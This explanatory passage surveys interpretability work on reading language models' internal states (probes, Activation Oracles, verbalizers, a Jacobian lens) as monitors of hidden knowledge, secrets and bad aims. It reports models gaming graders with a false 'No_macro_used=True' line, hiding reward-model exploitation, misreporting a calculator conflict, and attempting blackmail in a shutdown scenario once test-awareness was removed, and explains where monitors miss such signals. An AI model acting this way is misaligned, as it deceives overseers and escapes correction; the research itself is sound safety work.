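A model has hidden knowledge, by definition, only if an internal score outperforms every possible external score, but an experiment can test only a few. Gekhman and colleagues used one phrasing of each question and did not optimise their instructions. They acknowledge that a carefully written instruction might have produced much better answers.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most of one very small model's apparently hidden knowledge was already in its output probabilities. They gave the model, Qwen3-0.6B, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so it scored exactly 50 percent. A linear probe, tested on kinds of argument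 it hadn't trained on, distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. Part of that score came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe still reached 0.82 without the premises.

The model's preference for "YES" over "NO" was also stronger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89. As an invented example, suppose the score for "YES" exceeds the score for "NO" by 4 on valid conclusions and by 2 on invalid ones. The model then always answers "YES", but subtracting 3 from the difference would make it right in both cases. Subtracting a single number fitted on other arguments raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy, mostly by removing the same bias towards "YES". In Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities almost disappeared, with an AUC of 0.989 against 0.980.

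This is a serious problem when comparing a probe with a model's plain answers, but less so for Gekhman and colleagues. A constant bias towards "correct" raises the scores of all answers to a question equally, so it doesn't change their order or K. Gekhman and colleagues had also already used the model's probabilities and still found a gap.

It may matter more that Villuri and colleagues' models sometimes reversed their rankings when they had to reply with an arbitrary letter instead of "YES" or "NO". With one arrangement of the letters, Qwen3-4B had an AUC of only 0.03, so it almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones. Gekhman and colleagues also asked their models to judge answers by letter, with "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. If that format made the models' judgments less accurate, the best external score was too low and the gap of 40 percent too large. Repeating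 their experiment with plain words and a few worked examples would be a fairer test.

However, output probabilities don't always contain what a probe finds. Villuri and colleagues also asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a described series of moves on a grid ends at a given point. For two or three moves, the probe's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the output probabilities. For four to six moves, both were close to chance, which suggests that the model had not computed the endpoint.

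### Unable to say, badly asked, or unwilling

A model with hidden knowledge isn't necessarily lying. Lying ordinarily means asserting something you believe is false in order to mislead. Gemma's failure to name Volvo Buses can be explained without any intent to mislead, because the model was very unlikely to generate that phrase as an answer. Gekhman and colleagues compare such failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

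Qwen3-0.6B also wasn't hiding its verdicts when it called every conclusion valid, since it gave the same answer when that answer was true. The pretrained model already had this bias, so later training to please users didn't create it. The problem was a poor prompt, and adding a few examples removed most of the bias.

To show that a model is concealing information, researchers need evidence that it uses the information in its other behaviour, can express it, and still withholds it when asked. They can't be sure of all this in an ordinary model, so they train models to keep a known secret. In the most common version, named after the party game Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. In another, a model denies knowing the user's gender but adapts its advice to it, which is closer to lying.

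### Asking another model to read the states

A probe for a secret word needs a list of possible words and labelled examples of each. An activation reader needs neither, because it describes internal states in ordinary language. Unlike the Jacobian lens, it can write whole sentences.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers that answer questions about another model's states. An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and a placeholder token for each state to be read. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the state *v* to the oracle's own state *h* at the placeholder:

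new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so the added state has the same length as the oracle's own state. The oracle then generates its answer as usual.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about hidden instructions the other model had received, and others required a yes-or-no judgement about a text. In a third type of task, the oracle had to supply the words just before or after the place the state came from. Examples of this third type can be made from any text without human labels. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only ten hours on one high-end processor.

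The answers still have to come from somewhere, and nobody can label everything a state contains. Natural Language Autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't need labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The verbalizer receives a state *h* and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training reduces the average squared error:

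L = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a model might be representing at the end of a passage. After this stage, the reconstruction explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the states. Reinforcement learning raises this to between 60 and 80 percent.

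The two copies could have developed a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions also have some connection with what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete the couplet about the carrot, the description of its state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt a state from each version, and added the difference between the two states to the model's state. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

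But the verbalizer's output also includes made-up details. It may contain a quotation that doesn't appear in the text or the name of the wrong king from the right dynasty. Claims about the general theme are true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. More training did not make false claims rarer. These checks work only for claims about the visible text, not for claims about what the model privately represents.

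Activation Oracles invent details too, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find the oracles' mistakes harder to detect because the question suggests an answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian can make a plausible guess from the question alone. A verbalizer gets no such cue, so if it mentions Russian unprompted, that is better evidence that the model thinks the user is Russian.

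### Tests on secret words

Secret-word models test readers better than ordinary text does, because the word appears nowhere in the prompt and a reader made from the original model hasn't learned the secret. If the reader names the right word more often than chance, the information must have come from the states it reads.

Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to hint at a different word. They gave the models prompts meant to draw out the word and recorded the models' internal states during replies that did not reveal it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method based on internal states. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B had to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method based on internal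 states.

Prompting sometimes worked better than looking inside the model. In these tests and the one on the user's gender, the most successful method without internal access was to put words such as "The secret is" into the prompt and let the model finish the sentence. The oracles matched or beat this method on only two of the three tasks. A better prompt may therefore reveal a secret that a direct question does not.

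Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests with verbalizers in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's state from the secret-keeping model's state at the same token, which removes most of what the two have in common, and had the verbalizer describe the difference. On seven Qwen2.5-7B models set aside for testing, the descriptions included the secret word 9.2 percent of the time. The rate rose to 35.8 percent after further training on differences from six other secret-keeping models and on word analogies, with a bonus for naming the right word. The descriptions seldom mentioned the other models' secrets, so the verbalizer had not simply learned to list likely words. For Gemma 3 12B, the same kind of training raised the rate only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

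Verbalizers could often recover the secret from the model's states at tokens before the user's message. Fine-tuning had evidently changed those states even where the secret was no use for the task. A verbalizer made for the original model generally worked on lightly fine-tuned versions, but it failed on a version that had undergone extensive further training on code.

### A reader that learns not to report

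Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles trained on a secret-keeping model were worse at reading its secret than oracles trained on the original model. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five words, then trained oracles on the states of these versions or of the original model. The table shows how often the oracles recovered the secret from models trained only on the hinting game.

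| Oracle trained on the states of | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

Karvonen and colleagues reported a much lower rate, 21 percent, but their test differed in many ways. For example, they mixed the secret-word training with 90 percent ordinary conversation, which probably left a fainter trace of the word.

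An oracle trained on the "leaf" model had trouble reading "leaf" but could still read "moon", even from a single model that kept both secrets. The oracle had something like hidden knowledge of its own. A probe could still identify the secret from the oracle's states, and the oracle became more likely to name the word when Bersia and Gaintseva removed its fine-tuning from a group of middle layers.

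A likely explanation is that the secret was present throughout the oracle's training but was never the answer to a question, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it. The experiment covers only one base model and five words. The effect was also smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, and all the oracles were worse at reading those models. But the same thing could happen in an audit if developers trained an oracle on a suspect model and the trait they were looking for was present in all of that model's states.

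### Does a reader add anything to the prompt?

Readers may do well on ordinary tests simply because the tests are easy to answer from the text. A reader may also supply facts itself, as a strong probe may, because it is a language model with its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses "privileged" for information that can be obtained from a model's states but not by prompting it. Ashuach and colleagues asked a similar question about probes for correctness.

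Li and colleagues tested an earlier kind of trained reader, a precursor to Activation Oracles, with questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. On average, the reader answered 64 percent correctly from Llama 3.1 8B's states. Llama also scored 64 percent when it was given only the original text and the question. Ministral 8B scored 68 percent when given only the text and question, compared with 61 percent for the reader using its states.

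Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the states and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. On most types of question, this model did about as well as the reader, so the reader might have been recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. When they gave the reader knowledge that the model it was reading lacked, the reader often reported that knowledge as if it had come from the states.

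Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the tests they used to track their verbalizers' progress have the same weakness, because a language model that saw the full text would probably do well on all of them. Secret-word tests avoid this weakness only if the verbalizer has no other access to the secret. In one of Anthropic's audit experiments, the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so information about the hidden motive could have come from its own weights. The result may still be good enough for an auditor, but it is weaker evidence about what a particular state contained.

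Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a verbalizer's descriptions help someone tell true claims from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, a program wrote a short true account and several fluent accounts with one or two details changed. A language model then ranked the accounts using either the verbalizer's description or the conversation itself. The score, or gain, is the improvement over a baseline with shuffled descriptions, divided by the improvement a perfect ranking would give. If the baseline is 50 percent and the ranking is right 56 percent of the time, the gain is 12 percent.

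The gain from the descriptions was 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma, compared with 92 to 100 percent from the conversation. An Activation Oracle gave a gain of 19 percent, though it answered only one general question and was not given the competing accounts. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation a state came from. They conveyed the conversation's subject but few of its details.

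Better reconstruction wouldn't guarantee better descriptions. If the verbalizer always wrote "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "cat", and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back, the reconstruction would be just as accurate, but the description would mislead a human reader. Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can rule this out. In these experiments, private conventions like this did not explain the poor results. More likely, the results were poor because training rewards a description for resembling its state but never for excluding a similar but false account.

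Everything in those accounts could be checked against the conversation, so they could at best reveal what the text already showed. Denamganaï therefore also tested something the text doesn't settle, which is whether a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A second run without the hint showed whether it had, and a linear probe could detect this from the model's state. The verbalizers' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and neither they nor the oracle's answers helped much in determining its effect.

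## What internal states can tell a monitor

A monitor is a person or program that watches a model for signs of trouble, usually by reading what it writes. Reading the model's internal states as well is worthwhile if several premises hold:

- The model forms relevant assessments, such as "this is a test", before it writes them or without ever writing them.
- A reader, such as the Jacobian lens or a verbalizer, can recover those assessments.
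- The readings add something to what the text already shows.
- A clean reading, with no signs of trouble, is evidence that nothing is wrong.
- All of this stays true as developers train the model further.

The evidence gets weaker from the top of this list to the bottom.

### Assessments that come before the text

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read the emails, before it had written anything. The lens listed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. It also listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

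Such words don't show what the model will do. Most people who read those emails would think of blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 never attempted it in 180 ordinary runs on six versions of the scenario. A monitor that treated "leverage" as a sign of intent would have raised false alarms.

Training a model as an assistant seems to make its assessments appear earlier. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the lens listed "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the assistant-trained model, but "safe" when the dose was a standard 1,000 mg. For the base model, it listed words like "pain" and "feels" at both doses. The model doesn't need to judge the dose to predict "gone", but it will need that judgement for its reply. Ten prompts about hazards showed the same pattern.

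Some assessments may form only as the model acts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think the model noticed the discrepancy then and had not planned to deceive. A monitor could have caught this as it happened, but not in advance.

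### Recognising a test without saying so

A model may behave better than it would in ordinary use if it detects signs of a test, so developers want to know when this happens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish evaluation from deployment in six models, with an AUC above 0.7 for each. In more than 93.9 percent of 3,000 samples per model, the text contained no sign that the model had recognized a test. The study's random-probe control can't rule out that the trained probes relied on other differences between the two kinds of prompt, such as their style.

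Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized it was being tested without saying so, using 16 evaluations. They had the verbalizer describe Opus 4.6's state at 50 random tokens of each transcript, and counted Opus 4.6 as aware in that transcript if at least one description indicated that it thought it was in a test. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97 percent of a sample of 186.

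The control set was 50 transcripts of real coding sessions. The method flagged two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so the researchers checked their measure of this belief by changing things that ought to affect it. Steering the model's states towards "this is a test" raised the measure, and steering away lowered it, on all six evaluations they tried. When they rewrote prompts to sound more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

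Gurnee and colleagues repeated these experiments with a simple score based on how strongly the lens listed "fictional" and "simulation" compared with 100 unrelated words. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered this score on all eleven evaluations, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. But only ten of the sixteen evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations. Both readers evidently respond to how artificial a prompt seems, but it's harder to show that they measure a belief about being tested.

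Removing the representation gives more direct evidence that it affects behavior. In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "testing", from Sonnet 4.5's states. They ran each of the six versions 30 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

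In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on suspecting a test. Removing 28 directions at every token could also disturb the model in other ways, and the comparison with unaltered runs can't rule this out. Removing directions for unrelated words would help to separate such disturbances from the intended effect.

### Traces of bad aims

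Researchers test whether readers can detect a bad aim by using models they have deliberately given one. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They gave the same 40 ordinary coding prompts to four versions of the model from different stages of its training. When they forced the reply to begin with "I", the lens listed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" for the three later versions but almost never for the first, which had no training related to cheating.

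The signal was already strong in the second version, which had read documents describing ways to cheat but had not yet practised any. It may therefore partly reflect this reading rather than an inclination to cheat. On prompts that didn't involve coding, the lens showed no signal in any version.

Another model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim.

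Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an automated investigator to find out why a similar model behaved oddly. With a verbalizer, the investigator could identify the cause without seeing the training data, which it could not do reliably with sparse autoencoders. But the verbalizer was a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have drawn on its own weights. The verbalizer didn't help the investigator find significantly more of the odd behaviours. It made success more likely when the investigator could search all the training data, but not when the investigator could search only the pretraining documents, where searching alone already worked well.

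*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the more general objection that researchers can check what a reader reports about hidden aims only against aims they planted. For a model in ordinary use, they have no known hidden aims to check against.

A reading can still give researchers something to check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

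### What internal states add to the text

Monitoring a model's internal states is an alternative to monitoring its text. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much internal states improve the detection of wrong answers. Their baseline combined the words of the prompt and answer, the answer's format, and the model's token probabilities, stated confidence and consistency over repeated attempts.

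In the recall task, the model had to give the catalogue number of a security weakness or attack technique, and an answer counted as an error if the number didn't exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The table gives the AUC for each predictor.

| Model and task | Baseline | Internal states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
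| Llama 3.1 8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

On recall, a probe on internal states does very well by itself but adds almost nothing to a baseline that uses only the number the model gave. For Qwen, that baseline reached an AUC of 0.983. The same numbers could occur in both training and test data, so the baseline may have done well partly by memorizing which ones were false. Internal states might add more for numbers that weren't in the baseline's training data.

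On multiple-choice questions, internal states added 0.028 for Qwen and 0.039 for Llama. Llama's gain was 0.060 when the baseline left out its explanation and included only the text of the chosen option. A weak text baseline can therefore make internal states seem more useful than they are.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes a probe that used the model's internal states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles to predict, before the model stated an answer, whether it would be correct. The probe's AUC was 0.758, far above the 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. On 1,164 further questions, however, that confidence and some simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the internal states did.

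In 73 pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, the probe gave the right one a higher score 74 percent of the time, so it didn't rely only on how hard the question was. But a language model trained to make the same prediction from the 48 visible tokens did about as well, which means much of the information was also in the text.

How much a reading of internal states adds also depends on which model reads the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own states than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. A developer who can give a weaker model's text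 to a strong model may therefore gain little from the weaker model's states.

Internal states are most useful to a monitor for explaining why a model did something. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and included the line "No_macro_used=True". Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false, but the verbalizer's descriptions of the model's internal states also indicated that it was thinking about a grader and meant to mislead it.

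Claims about motives are also the hardest to check. Bazzani and Mossing tested a simple case: whether a mark next to a wrong option caused the model's error. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the verbalizer made its descriptions more useful for determining this, and they suggest that the model's internal states may contain little information about it. But in two other models, Denamganaï could detect a hint's influence with a linear probe even though the verbalizers never mentioned it, so the verbalizers were missing information that those models' states contained.

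### Why a clean reading proves little

The value of a clean reading depends on how often the reader detects a problem that is really there. Suppose 1 percent of transcripts involve a hidden bad aim, and a reader raises an alarm on 20 percent of those and on 4 percent of the others (all numbers here are invented). The chance of a bad aim after a clean reading is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.96) ≈ 0.0083

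A clean reading lowers the chance of a bad aim only from 1 percent to 0.83 percent. If the reader detected 90 percent of bad aims, a clean reading would lower it to about 0.1 percent. Nobody knows the detection rate for real hidden aims.

Methods that read a model's internal states can miss even what the model writes openly. In the blackmail test, the verbalizer detected suspicion of a test less often than Opus 4.6 expressed it in writing. One reason is that the verbalizer described only 50 tokens sampled from responses thousands of tokens long. But its descriptions also failed to mention a test at tokens right next to the model's written statements of suspicion.

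Current tools for reading internal states capture only part of a state. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's states. Changes to this small part can have large effects, but at least one decision in another model depended entirely on the rest of the state. Verbalizers capture more of the variance, but usually at only one layer. In the model with the hidden aim, the output of a verbalizer trained on a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models, but the output of one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

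A model may also use a feature that never becomes reportable. For example, Sonnet 4.5 continued past-tense passages correctly although "past" didn't appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a bad behaviour could become equally automatic with enough practice, and they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a similar concern about verbalizers, because a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to put the trigger into words, even if other methods can detect it.

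Verbalizing the state at every token is also impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because a verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each state. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the states over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped to reveal invented facts, because signs of the invention were present throughout the passage, but it made secret words harder to find, because they appeared mostly at the start of a reply. Someone running a monitor can't choose in advance how much text to average over without knowing what to look for.

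### Whether readings survive further training

Developers often fine-tune a model after they have built a reader for it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers built for four original models read twelve fine-tuned versions, each of which had learned to conceal a word. The verbalizers named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, so they still worked after light fine-tuning, but a reading at a single position would usually have missed it. More extensive training can make a verbalizer fail, as happened with one applied to a version of its model trained much further on code.

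Training the reader for longer doesn't always help. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs and found that every measure of usefulness improved during the first 100 steps. After that, some kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a text's historical period and the mathematical steps the model didn't write out. The reconstructions kept improving, so progress on the training objective no longer meant that the descriptions were more useful to an auditor.

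Safety training can change the readings along with the behaviour. In the model that cheated on programming tasks, it weakened the lens's signal and improved behaviour in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when working on code as an agent. Four versions of one model are too few to show whether the signal and the behaviour always change together.

Gurnee and colleagues also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupts its work and asks it to reflect. The model then reported on its work more honestly, even when no one interrupted it. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the training, the lens listed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly", and removing 176 directions for such words raised the score to 0.22.

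In this case, the new readings reflected a real change in behaviour. But the experiment also shows that training a model's outputs can change the lens's readings. If developers choose or train models partly for their clean readings, those readings stop being independent evidence of good behaviour.

### Would myopic models be easier to oversee?

Wu and colleagues propose changing the model rather than the monitor. Myopic training gives a model no incentive to compute anything solely for later tokens, so a monitor might have less hidden preparation to look for.

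The drop in performance was small for GPT-2 on ordinary text but large on multiplication, and it grew with model size in the Pythia models. It could therefore be largest for large models doing difficult tasks, the models that most need oversight.

Wu and colleagues measured how much myopic training hurts performance but not how much it helps a monitor, and there are reasons to expect the benefit to be modest. Circuit sharing can still produce features that aren't needed to predict the next token. A suspicion of being tested can affect the next word, so it would still be useful to a myopic model. Later training that rewards whole responses could also bring back the incentive to prepare for later tokens, unless developers made that training myopic too.

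A myopic model, which has no incentive to prepare for later tokens, might give a monitor less warning. Claude's judgement that 8,000 mg of Tylenol is dangerous appeared while it was still reading the user's message, although only its later reply could use it. A myopic model might not form that judgement until it began to answer.
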